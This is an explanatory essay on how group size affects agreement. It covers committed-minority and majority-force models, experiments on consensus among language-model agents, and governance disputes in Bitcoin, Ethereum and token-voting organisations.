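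Vilela and colleagues suggest that such a process could protect blockchains and groups of AI agents even if up to 49% of participants are adversarial. Their simulations don't test this, because minority agents switch as soon as their neighbours outnumber them, whereas a real attacker would refuse to. The planted players in the naming game did refuse, and at 37% of the group they prevailed over the most popular label every time, though the other players were divided among many different labels.

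A tiny minority's success in changing a convention can depend on how readily everyone else settles on one. In simulations by Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, people could learn a new convention without giving up the old one. A single committed dissenter among 327 pupils failed to spread the new convention when the others always settled on whichever one had just worked. When they did so only about a third of the time, the dissenter eventually converted the whole school in 95% of runs. With a committed minority of 3% and slightly more reluctance to settle, both conventions survived. Very small and very large conversations helped the minority more than medium-sized ones.

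### Dunbar's number

The size of a group may also limit how well its members know one another. In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared primate species and found that those with a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain tended to live in larger groups. He argued that the brain limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of, and that groups above that limit struggle to stay together. Extending the trend to humans gave a group size of 148, usually rounded to 150. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* also includes limits on time, memory and motivation in its summary of the theory.

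Evidence on people's social lives seems to fit the figure of 150. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists studies of Christmas card lists, wedding guests, phone calls and Facebook friends, with averages between 78 and 250 and an overall mean of about 154. Dunbar and Richard Sosis also examined the sizes at which utopian communities split and, according to *The fractal structure of communities of practice*, found that 50, 150 and 500 were especially common. Organisations have used the figure too. The Swedish tax authority, for example, reorganised its offices to keep each below 150 people.

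In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated Dunbar's calculation with newer data and methods that account for similarities between closely related species. The model they considered the best test used 71 primate species and predicted an average human group of 69 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 292. Other models gave averages from 16 to 134, with an interval of 7 to 583 around the highest estimate. Dunbar's own interval, as reported in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, was only 100 to 230.

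Lindenfors and colleagues also point out that the regression predicts an average, not an upper limit. They add that food and predators may explain primate group sizes better than brains do, and that institutions help people live in larger groups. However, *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* still derives a natural group size of about 150 from the primate data.

The criticism of the derivation is convincing, since an interval from 4 to 292 fits almost any theory of human groups. It doesn't refute the surveys of personal networks, but their averages depend heavily on what counts as a relationship. The surveys also measure how many people one person knows, which doesn't directly limit how many can agree. In the simulations by Vilela and colleagues, 50,000 agents reached unanimity with about ten neighbours each, because opinions spread through chains of contacts. But a limit on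 relationships becomes an obstacle when agreement depends on everyone knowing everyone else. A person with 150 contacts can know everyone in a village of that size, but only 1% of a town of 15,000.

### When a small lead grows

Whether members come to think alike depends largely on what happens to a small lead. Suppose that 51% of a large group hold one opinion. The rules discussed so far then give these chances that the next person to join or reconsider will hold it:

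| Rule | Chance |
|---|---|
| One random member judges each newcomer and errs 10% of the time | 50.8% |
| A person copies one random member | 51.0% |
| Two random members, with the same error rate, must both approve a newcomer | 51.6% |
| A person adopts the majority opinion of ten random members | 52.5% |

The newcomer figures assume an evenly split pool of applicants. As the group grows, the lead tends to shrink if the chance is below 51% and grow if it is above 51%. *Exact log-odds representation and mean-field criticality of a growing social group model* (Ke and Meng, 2026) shows that, in the admission model, a small lead grows if k × (1 − 2η) is greater than one, where k is again the number of judges. A single judge who ever errs cannot meet this condition. An uneven pool adds a constant push towards the opinion that more applicants hold, which can outweigh the effect of the judges.

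Size matters in the admission model because the rule is applied again with each new member. In the consensus simulations and the naming game, a larger group is less likely to depart by chance from its starting majority or its most common ideas, so the outcome is more predictable. The outcome still depends on the population, so if two populations commonly use different labels, enlarging both should make them differ more reliably.

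## Groups of language-model agents choosing between two options

In simulations of how opinions spread, a programmer usually writes the rule by which each agent picks its opinion. When a language model picks the opinion, researchers have to find the rule by experiment. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) did this for ten models in *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*. They concluded that most of the models have a critical group size, above which agents running on the model can no longer agree, and compared these limits to Dunbar's number for people.

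Later experiments found models with no such limit, and groups whose choices became more predictable as the groups grew. The studies differ in what each agent reads before choosing and in how many dissenters they allow, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### Fifty agents and two letters

Each run of the experiment had four steps:

1. Half of the n agents started with the opinion "k" and half with "z".
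2. The program picked one agent at random and sent the model a list of all the other agents, under random names such as "X7v", with the letter that each supported. The prompt called them "all your friends" and asked which opinion the model wanted to support.
3. The model's answer became that agent's new opinion.
4. The program repeated steps 2 and 3 until every agent held the same opinion or the run reached a time limit.

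The agents had no memory, and the prompt left out the chosen agent's current opinion. It contained no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so in effect one model repeatedly answered the same question about a changing list.

The two options had meaningless letters as names because models are often biased towards one word over another. Given "yes" and "no", for example, they chose "yes" much more often. A slight bias remained even with single letters, so the program swapped "k" and "z" at random between steps to cancel it out.

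With 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached it in the same amount of time, and neither option ended up with more than about 75% of the agents.

### The majority force

To describe each model's behaviour, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose k when a given share of the group supported it. In their formula, m is the average opinion and not the number of options. It equals the number of agents supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by n, so it runs from −1 to 1. A group split 60 to 40 in favour of k has m = 0.2. The chance that the next agent chooses k is roughly

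P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. If β is zero, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. If β is very large, it nearly always sides with the majority, however narrow. The curve fitted all the models well except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

The table works out the formula for a weak and a strong majority force:

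| Share supporting k | Chance of choosing k if β = 0.5 | Chance of choosing k if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 69% |
| 80% | 65% | 92% |
| 98% | 72% | 98% |
| 100% | 73% | 98% |

Suppose 60 of 100 agents support k. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing k, which is less than k's current share, so the lead tends to shrink. The group drifts back to an even split and keeps fluctuating around it. If β is 2, the next agent has a 69% chance of choosing k, so the lead tends to grow until k's share reaches about 98%, where the chance of choosing k equals its share.

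For a small lead m, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so the chance of choosing k is about ½(1 + βm). The lead grows only if this chance is larger than the share that already supports k, ½(1 + m), which requires β to be greater than 1. The same formula appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of all the others.

### Why unanimity needs a stronger force in a larger group

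A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority but may never produce unanimity. Even an agent that reads a unanimous list departs from it with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 2% when β is 2. A group of n agents close to unanimity therefore has about n × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls to one when

β = (ln n)/2,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Above this value, a moment without dissenters soon comes along by chance, and the run ends. Below it, unanimity requires a rare coincidence, and the average wait grows exponentially with n. De Marzo and colleagues derived the same threshold by asking when ordinary fluctuations around the group's usual majority are large enough to reach unanimity.

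The required force, β, is about 2 for 50 agents, 3.5 for 1,000 and 6.9 for a million. If β is 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average, and all the agents agree roughly a third of the time. A group of 1,000 has about 21 dissenters on average, and the chance that all the agents agree at a given moment is less than one in 100 million.

So a group can exceed its critical size even if its agents follow the majority as well as before. With β fixed at 2, the critical size is about 55. Yet in a group of 1,000 such agents, 98% would still support the same letter, and two agents picked at random would agree 96% of the time. The larger group would no longer be unanimous, for much the same reason that a population isn't unanimous when a few people always dissent.

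### The critical sizes

Arithmetic was only part of what De Marzo and colleagues found, because the majority force itself tended to fall as the groups grew. In the 2025 revision of their paper, they defined a model's critical size as the point where its falling β meets the rising threshold of (ln n)/2:

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
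| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | above 3.5 |

Newer models have replaced all of these. The figures also depend on the definition of critical size. The 2024 version of the paper used β = 1 as the criterion and put the critical size of Llama 3 70B at about 50.

Across the ten models, those with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects, tended to have a stronger majority force (correlation 0.75). The length of text a model can process was a weaker predictor (0.49), and with so few models this correlation could easily be due to chance. De Marzo and colleagues took the results as a sign that language understanding limits the size of group that can agree.

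A test by De Marzo and colleagues suggests that the weaker models could find the majority in a long list but often failed to adopt it. They gave the models a sequence of letters and asked which letter was more frequent. When each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the sequence, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84% of the time for 51 letters and 80% for 501. With 501 letters, it did better than GPT-4 Turbo (75%), although GPT-3.5 Turbo agents could not follow a majority in groups as small as 20.

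The wording of the prompt also mattered. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions, one of which described joining a group on a social network. GPT-4 Turbo behaved much the same under all of them, but two of the five produced a very different curve for Llama 3 70B. Llama's critical size therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Newer models and longer lists

Two years later, three of the same researchers took part in a larger study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" and "cats" against "dogs". The procedure was the same, except that the prompt described the others as AI agents instead of friends. For three models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini) and three of the opinion pairs, the researchers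 measured the adoption curve in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The majority force stayed the same or rose slightly with group size.

This contradicts the general decline reported in 2024, but the options, the prompt and the models had all changed. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) gave the original prompt to six models. The majority force fell with group size for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. It stayed flat at about 1.9 for a DeepSeek model, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 always followed even narrow majorities at every size. Since the prompt was the same, differences between models alone can explain much of the conflict.

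Itkin, an independent researcher, argues that the critical size reflects how well a model perceives proportions. A list with 520 supporters of k and 480 of z has the same proportions as one with 52 and 48, so a model that perceived proportions perfectly would respond to both the same way. Every model he tested followed a majority of 75% to 25% however long the list was. In the models whose β fell, only the response to narrow majorities weakened. When Itkin added the number of supporters of each letter to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling.

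That is good evidence that GPT-4o had trouble getting from the list to the majority, but weaker evidence that it was unable to tell which opinion was in the majority. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance did not decline with group size. In the counting test by De Marzo and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on nearly even sequences fell only from 82.5% to 76% as the sequences grew from 51 letters to 501. The model may be able to work out the majority when asked for it, but do so less reliably when asked which opinion to support. Adding the totals could help by removing the need to count or by drawing attention to the majority, and Itkin did not test these separately.

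The critical sizes are much less certain than the difference between models. Itkin estimated a critical size of about 900 agents for GPT-4o, more than ten times the earlier figure, and about 1,600 for Llama 3.3 70B. He used a newer Llama model and the looser criterion of β = 1, and he notes that his method overestimates the majority force in small groups.

Itkin's claim that groups of some models can agree at any size also depends on the criterion. The DeepSeek model's majority force of 1.9 keeps about 97% of a group on the same side at any size, so its critical size is infinite by Itkin's definition but only about 45 by the unanimity criterion. The claim is better supported for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, provided that they keep counting perfectly in larger groups than Itkin tested.

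### Groups that agree against their own lean

Opinions with a meaning add a complication, because a model may favour one of them. De Marzo and colleagues allowed for this in 2026 by adding a bias, h, to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The bias, h, has the same effect as extra support for the option an agent leans towards. If h is 0.2, an agent that reads an evenly split list behaves as though the list were split 60 to 40 in favour of that option.

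A majority on the other side can still keep itself going. Suppose that β is 2 and every agent has a bias of 0.2 towards A. Shown an even split, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. But if 94% of the group supports B, the next agent chooses B 94% of the time, so the majority for B persists. With this β, such a majority can last as long as the bias is below about 0.27. The general limit is

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh √(1 − 1/β),

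where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. A stronger majority force raises the limit.

The simulations showed both possibilities. When 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved towards the first. When 90% of them started with the second, the group ended up supporting it in almost every run. With smaller initial majorities, the result could go either way. A group choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always moved towards renewable energy, even when nearly all its members started with fossil fuels. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5 mini.

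The agents' bias toward one option tended to weaken as the groups grew, perhaps because a longer list of other agents' opinions takes up more of the prompt. Larger groups may therefore be slightly more likely to get stuck on the option their members lean against, though they would still agree as much as smaller groups.

### When agents meet in pairs

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents played a naming game like the one that people played with unfamiliar shapes. In each round, two random agents each chose one of two words, and both gained 100 points if the words matched or lost 50 if they differed. The model received a description of up to five of an agent's latest rounds and had to predict what that player would do next. The prompt did not include a list of the whole group or the number of players.

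An agent can remember only five rounds, so its memory has 1,365 possible states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in every state, then ran the simulations from these stored probabilities. This let them study groups of more than 10,000 agents without querying a model for each choice. They checked the method against groups of live models, and the results closely matched.

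Groups of nearly every size settled on one word, and the choice of word was more predictable in larger groups. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but 63% of the smallest groups in one comparison settled on "African". The share rose to 72%, 98% and finally 100% in successively larger groups. As in the naming game with people, chance matters less in a larger group, and the model's typical response to its recent rounds determines the outcome. The group size at which the choice became certain ranged from two agents for one pair of words on Llama 3.1 to about 10,000 for another pair on Qwen's QwQ-32B.

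The exceptions were large groups of Llama agents, which often failed to settle between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", and a few small groups of Qwen agents choosing between "husband" and "wife". For "less" and "more", the calculations show that unanimity on either word would be unstable, because a few deviations would tend to spread. For each of the other two pairs, unanimity would be unstable on one word and only borderline stable on the other.

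The favoured word could also change with group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Testing one agent or a small group would therefore have given the wrong prediction for a larger group.

The main differences between the four studies are as follows:

| Study | What an agent reads | Options | Effect of a larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
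| De Marzo and colleagues, 2024 | Everyone else's opinion | Meaningless letters | Majority force falls |
| Flint and colleagues, 2025 | Its own last five rounds | Pairs of words | Choice becomes more predictable |
| De Marzo and colleagues, 2026 | Everyone else's opinion | Mostly political positions | Majority force steady or slightly higher, bias weaker |
| Itkin, 2026 | Everyone else's opinion | Meaningless letters | Majority force falls in three models out of six |

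The decline appears only where each agent has to process a list that grows with the group, and only in some models. In the naming game, an agent's task is the same in a group of ten as in a group of 10,000. Flint and colleagues also used a more lenient test of agreement, counting a group as settled once 98% of recent rounds ended in a match. A group of 1,000 can pass that test with about ten dissenters, but it would fail the unanimity criterion.

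### Adding agents to a group of people

A group can also change when AI agents take the place of people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, kept the size at 24 and varied the number of agents. For 40 rounds, random pairs of players each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. More similar sentences earned the human players more money. The players knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many. Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity of everyone's final sentences:

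| AI agents out of 24 | Average similarity | Share of pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.751 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.534 | 46% |
| 12 | 0.594 | 52% |
| 18 | 0.725 | 39% |

Agreement was higher with three agents than with none, much lower with eight or twelve, and high again with eighteen. Part of this may simply reflect the mix of pairs (last column). The agents' sentences resembled one another from the start, so if people and agents each kept to their own style, average similarity would be lowest when mixed pairs were most common. This can't be the whole explanation, because similarity was lower with eight agents than with twelve. The players also adapted to one another's way of describing the figure. With three agents, the agents seemed to adapt to the people more than the people adapted to them, though three is too few to be sure. With eight or more,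 the people adapted more.

Judging from the participant numbers, each row of the table covers only one group. One group of 24 may agree more than another by chance, and comparing many sentences within each group cannot rule this out. The rise and fall is therefore worth testing again and is not yet an established effect. When the eight agents ran on a smaller model, similarity rose back to 0.725, so any thresholds probably also depend on the model.

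With three agents, the shared vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit", whereas with eighteen it consisted of words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", and comparisons to real things had almost disappeared. People in the larger group were less satisfied with the final description, even though their sentences had converged about as well as in the smaller group. There were only six of them, which also limits what their answers can show.

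This experiment widened the group's membership without making the group larger, so it provides no evidence on whether a mixed group of 240 would agree less than a mixed group of 24.

### What the agents had no reason to dispute

Except in the mixed groups, all the agents in a group were copies of a single model, so they shared any bias toward one option. No agent had a stake in which option won. In the naming game, both players earned the same points for a match on either word. These choices are like deciding which side of the road to drive on, where the difficulty is getting everyone to choose the same side.

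Groups whose members want different things could behave very differently, even with the same majority force. For example, suppose that β is 2, half the agents have a bias of 0.5 towards A, and the other half have an equal bias towards B. When the group is evenly split, each agent chooses the option it is biased towards 88% of the time. If A then gains a small lead, the formula predicts that the lead will shrink on average until the group is evenly split again. A large group of these agents therefore forms no lasting majority, whereas 98% of them would end up choosing the same option if they had no biases.

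Even this example leaves out bargaining. Agents that represent different customers or companies might offer concessions, conceal what they want or refuse to give way, as people with a veto do. An agent that only reports which opinion it supports can do none of these things, so the critical sizes are little help in predicting whether a thousand negotiating agents could reach a deal.

A group can agree and still reach a bad outcome. When the options are arbitrary labels such as k and z, agreement is all the group can achieve, but on a factual question a strong majority force can do harm. If the first few agents to answer are wrong, the others may copy them, and a thousand matching answers then contain little more evidence than the first few. Condorcet's jury theorem supports using large groups only when members' errors are sufficiently independent, so it is better for accuracy to collect agents'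 answers before they read one another's. Even then, copies of one model are likely to share many errors.

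## Bitcoin, Ethereum and organisations governed by token votes

Groups of language models can fail to agree because nothing requires an agent to follow the others. In a blockchain network, every computer runs software with a fixed procedure for reaching agreement. Thousands of computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of the Bitcoin ledger, which records who owns which coins. The procedure keeps these copies the same without a central operator. The people who run the nodes have found it much harder to agree on what the software's rules should be.

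Computers called miners collect transactions into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. About every ten minutes, one of them succeeds and adds a block to the chain. If two succeed at nearly the same time, nodes eventually follow whichever branch has more computing work behind it. Most users don't care which branch wins, because both contain valid transactions, and any left out of the winning branch can usually go into a later block.

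Computing work cannot settle a dispute about the rules in the same way. A node rejects any block that breaks its own rules, however much work went into it. If two groups of nodes enforce incompatible rules, the chain can split into two that share a history only up to the split. A *soft fork* tightens the rules, so older software still accepts the new blocks. A *hard fork* permits something that older software rejects, so people must upgrade to stay on the same chain.

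### When the computers have preferences

Wood, Mendes and Pulaj (2024), in *Distributed Agreement in the Arrovian Framework*, studied computers that do care about the outcome. Each of n computers starts with its own ranking of m options, exchanges messages with the others and then outputs a ranking. Up to t of them may crash. The procedure must meet two conditions:

- If all the computers that don't crash prefer one option to another, their outputs must do so too.
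- The outputs must roughly agree. Either there is a limit on how many different rankings they contain, or any two of them must lie within a certain distance of each other.

This is much less than Arrow required, since the outputs needn't be identical and there is no independence condition, but the task can still be impossible.

Three computers, one of which may crash, start with the rankings from the three-person cycle: ABC, BCA and CAB. The first computer receives the other two rankings, and only the second's places B above A. The second might crash at the last moment, which would leave two survivors that unanimously rank A above B, so the first must output a ranking with A above B. Since the third might crash instead, the first must also rank B above C. It must therefore output ABC, its own ranking, and the other two must likewise output theirs. If no computer crashes, the result is three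 different rankings.

Wood and colleagues proved that the same problem arises whenever computers may hold any ranking and the number of options is at least the number of computers divided by the number of possible crashes. With 100 computers, ten possible crashes and ten options, no procedure can guarantee fewer than ten different rankings, or that every two of them will disagree about fewer than 25 of the 45 pairs of options.

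The number n/t comes from the size of the cycle. Each link in it, such as A over B, can have at most t opponents, because only then might all the opponents crash. Every computer opposes at least one link, since no consistent ranking runs in a circle. The cycle therefore needs at least n/t links, and as many options:

| Computers | Possible crashes | Options needed for the impossibility |
|---|---|---|
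| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

If the number of possible crashes stays the same, a larger group needs more options before the theorem applies. If a tenth of the group may crash, ten options are enough for it to apply at any group size. These figures assume a known limit on how long messages take. Without that limit, the threshold number of options is slightly lower, at (n − t)/t, where n is the number of members and t is the number that may crash. Adding members does not by itself make the problem worse in either case.

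Blockchain protocols avoid the impossibility because their nodes only have to settle on one valid order of transactions, and that order doesn't have to respect every preference the surviving nodes share. The theorem leaves out persuasion and side payments, so it can't be used to predict how a dispute between people will end.

### Ethereum after the DAO theft

In the spring of 2016, an investment fund called The DAO collected about 12 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The fund had no managers. Its investors were to vote on how to spend the money, and a program on the blockchain would carry out their decisions. On 17 June, somebody used a flaw in the program to move about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into an account that would stay locked for several weeks. The Ethereum community had three options:

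- It could do nothing, on the principle that the program's code was the contract and the investors had accepted it.
- It could freeze the money through a soft fork, with miners refusing any transaction that moved it.
- It could return the money to the investors through a hard fork.

The freeze was the obvious compromise, and developers released software for it. Researchers then found that attackers could use the new rule to swamp miners with unpaid work, so the developers abandoned the freeze. Only two options remained, so a majority cycle was impossible, but some of the minority would not accept the majority's choice.

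Nobody had the authority to decide for everyone. Developers wrote the software, miners chose whether to run it, and exchanges chose which chain to trade under the name of ether. The main measure of support was a vote on a website called Carbonvote, which weighted each vote by the amount of ether the voter held. About 87% of the vote favoured returning the money, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Some mining pools also polled their members.

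The hard fork took place on 20 July, supported by about 85% of miners. A minority kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held ether before the split now had the same amount on each chain. The investors got their money back on the new chain, while the thief kept it on Ethereum Classic. The split could satisfy both sides because it duplicated the disputed money, which would be impossible with cash in a bank.

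### Bitcoin's block-size conflict

Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, limited blocks to one megabyte in 2010, which leaves room for only a few transactions per second. By 2015, the blocks were filling up. Larger blocks would make payments cheaper, but they would also make a node more expensive to run, so fewer people could check the ledger for themselves. The main proposals asked for very different levels of support:

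| Proposal | Change | Support required |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin XT (2015) | 8 MB blocks, doubling every two years | 75% of 1,000 blocks |
| Bitcoin Classic (2016) | 2 MB blocks | 75% of 1,000 blocks |
| Segregated Witness, or SegWit (2016) | More room, by moving signatures outside the old limit | 95% of 2,016 blocks |
| SegWit2x (2017) | SegWit first, then a doubling of the block size | 80% of 336 blocks for the first step |

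Miners show their support by putting a signal in the blocks they produce, so the share of blocks with the signal measures computing power rather than the number of people. SegWit needed the signal in 95% of blocks, so miners with just over 5% of the computing power could stop it. In early 2017, only about 30% of blocks carried the signal.

Two events ended the deadlock. In May, more than 50 companies, including miners with over 80% of the computing power, agreed on SegWit2x. Meanwhile, a group of users who wanted SegWit without larger blocks announced that from 1 August their nodes would reject every block that did not signal for it. If miners ignored the threat, they risked producing coins that some users would not accept. Miners adopted SegWit within weeks.

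Supporters of larger blocks left on 1 August and launched Bitcoin Cash, with an eight-megabyte block limit. In November, the organisers of SegWit2x cancelled its second step because it lacked broad enough support. Agreement among most miners was not enough to change the rules, because users and exchanges could refuse to follow. Each group therefore had something close to a veto over the others.

The split ended the argument over which limit Bitcoin should have, but the people who left still disagreed about other things. Bitcoin Cash split in 2018 and again in 2020. It was still trading in September 2026, at about $351 a coin against just under $86,000 for Bitcoin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Cash Explodes As Traders Pile In*.

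The Ethereum dispute lasted about five weeks and the Bitcoin dispute more than two years. Bitcoin had the larger community, but it also had higher thresholds and no founder still present to rally people behind one option. The Ethereum community also faced a deadline because of a locked account. Given these other differences, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Core, Knots and data in transactions

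Bitcoin transactions can carry text, images and other data unrelated to payments. Most nodes run Bitcoin Core, a program that by default used to pass on such data only in small amounts. In October 2025, its developers raised the default limit for one common type of data field from 83 bytes to about 100,000. They argued that the old limit no longer worked, because people could send transactions directly to miners or hide data where it did more harm. Many opponents switched to Bitcoin Knots, an alternative with stricter filters. By the end of the year, roughly a fifth of publicly visible nodes ran it.

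At that point, the two sides could disagree without splitting the chain, because each node can choose which transactions to pass on before they are in a block. Ohm (2025), in *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (BIP 110), proposed a common rule instead. For one year, most data fields larger than 256 bytes would make a block invalid. Ohm argued that someone who stores an image pays one miner once, while every node operator bears the cost of storing it. Ohm accepted that people could still split their data into smaller pieces, and that in rare cases the new rules could freeze somebody's funds.

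*ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)* required signals in 1,109 of 2,016 blocks, or 55%. Earlier soft forks had required 90% to 95%, according to In Bitcoin We Trust's *8 Hours, 2 Blocks, 0 Survivors* (2026). The 55% threshold only allowed the rules to start early, before a deadline of about 1 September 2026. For a period before that deadline, supporters' nodes would reject every block without the signal. Todd, in *bip 110 code review*, expected these nodes to "fork off into a separate coin" with little or no mining power.

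The chain split on 8 August. The tactic that had helped SegWit in 2017 failed this time because few miners followed. The next day, in *BIP 110*, a thread on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, Atack (2026) proposed closing the matter. A developer called Murch replied that just under 2.5% of blocks had signalled support and that the minority chain had grown by two blocks while the main chain grew by 134. Greg Tonoski, who ran one of the minority nodes, objected that the new rules were in force and that an estimated 18,000 nodes enforced them. The signalling figure and the node count could both be right, because one person can run many nodes cheaply, whereas signalling in a large share of blocks takes a large share of the computing power. Neither figure shows how many people were on each side.

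Dashjr, who maintains Knots, estimates in *Draft BIP* that about 0.15% of the earlier mining power remained on the minority chain. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle only every 2,016 blocks, and with so little mining power the next adjustment was 25 years away. Around the end of August, the minority adopted a different puzzle that existing mining machines cannot solve. The temporary soft fork had become a separate system with its own block format.

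In November 2026, each side could have the rules it wanted, but the two still disagreed about which chain was Bitcoin. Dashjr gives that name to the minority chain and calls the other one "Spamcoin".

### What 98% approval means

The DAO gave its name to a class of organisations, decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which keep their rules and often their money in programs on a blockchain. Members usually have one vote for each token they own. Talmon (2023), in *Social Choice Around Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, cites a count of 10,577 active DAOs with five million members at the end of 2022. Together they controlled more than $9.5 billion.

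Token votes often look almost unanimous. In December 2026, a vote on an upgrade to Stacks, a network built on Bitcoin, closed with 100% approval, according to Coin Insider's *Stacks 4.1 Hard Fork Sets Clarity 7 as Default* (2026). Johnnatan Messias and colleagues found in *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) that proposals at Compound, a lending service, received 89% approval on average. But on average, fewer than three voters supplied half of the votes. The ten most powerful voters held 58% of the voting power at Compound and 45% at Uniswap, a token exchange.

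Other studies also found voting power concentrated in a few accounts. Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues reported this in a 2023 study of 21 DAOs, as Robin Fritsch and colleagues had in 2022 for Compound, Uniswap and a third DAO. In those three, the largest voters rarely overturned what the rest of the community wanted. Concentrated power therefore doesn't always change the result, but it does mean that an organisation with 100,000 token holders can decide much like a committee of ten. In that case, the number of holders is a poor measure of the group's size.

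Turnout in token votes can be very low. In Uniswap's first binding vote, in October 2020, about 39.6 million tokens supported a proposal and 0.7 million opposed it. Despite 98% approval, the proposal failed because it needed 40 million votes in favour, which was 4% of all tokens, although many of these had not yet reached the public. A random 4% of a large membership would be an excellent sample, but these voters selected themselves, so the result is compatible with almost any level of support among the holders who didn't vote.

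Approval also depends on which proposals reach a vote. Many DAOs discuss ideas on a forum and hold an informal poll first, and sponsors have little reason to pursue an idea that is likely to fail. Suppose support for members' ideas is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and only those with more than 80% support go to a binding vote. Average approval in those votes will be 90%, even though the average idea has 50% support. People who dislike an organisation's direction can also sell their tokens, which removes them from later votes.

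High approval is therefore weak evidence of agreement unless turnout is high and the dropped proposals are known. The approval figures above also do not show whether larger DAOs are more divided, because none of them compares small DAOs with large ones. Talmon writes that simple votes on proposals work less well as membership and the number of proposals grow, but this is a premise of his research agenda, not a measurement. A useful comparison of small and large DAOs would count abandoned proposals as well as close votes, and account for the possibility that larger DAOs control more money and face harder decisions.

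### Letting fewer people decide

Members of a large DAO have little influence on any one vote and limited time to study it. Talmon discusses delegation as a way to demand less of their attention. In *liquid democracy*, members can vote directly or hand their vote to someone else, who may pass it on. If 100,000 members choose 20 delegates, the number of pairs who might need to negotiate drops from about five billion to 190.

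Delegation makes bargaining easier but doesn't bring members' preferences closer together. It can also increase the concentration of power that token voting already produces, because popular delegates collect votes from people who may never check how those delegates vote. Members may also not consider themselves bound by concessions a delegate makes in negotiation.

A random panel also saves attention, and nobody can gain power by collecting votes. Its accuracy depends on the size of the panel and hardly on the size of the community. Whether the community has 10,000 members or ten million, a panel of 101 will nearly always agree with a 60% majority but will often vote against a 51% majority, so close questions need a larger panel or a second vote.

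Random panels are particularly difficult for blockchain communities because anyone can open a thousand accounts to improve their chances of selection. Drawing tokens instead of accounts removes that incentive, but then most seats may go to the same few large holders. A fair panel requires some way to identify people, and many users joined these systems to avoid being identified.

### Answering objections instead of counting them

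The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has no formal membership, and its working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains that a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. Participants may hum for or against an idea to show the chair where objections remain, but the loudness of the hum doesn't decide the matter.

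Under this standard, a group with a hundred people in favour and five against does not have rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. Five in favour and a hundred against can be rough consensus, for example if the hundred all turned up to repeat an objection that the group has already answered. The group's work grows with the number of different objections, so a thousand people with the same complaint need only one good reply. The standard also makes recruiting supporters less useful, which suits a group that anyone can join.

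Someone still has to judge whether a reply to an objection is good enough. In IETF working groups the chairs do this, and participants can appeal their decisions. Bitcoin has no chairs. When Atack proposed to close BIP 110, he noted that anyone could close it if nobody objected for four weeks. Read literally, this lets one person keep a proposal open by objecting. Murch treated Tonoski's objection more as the IETF might, by answering it and concluding that the proposal was obsolete, but there was no chair to make Tonoski accept the answer.

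Rough consensus also works better when objections can be resolved by changing the design. In the Ethereum dispute, nobody could show that it was a technical mistake to prioritise the code over the investors' losses, or the reverse. A group in that kind of dispute can answer every argument and still be as divided as before.

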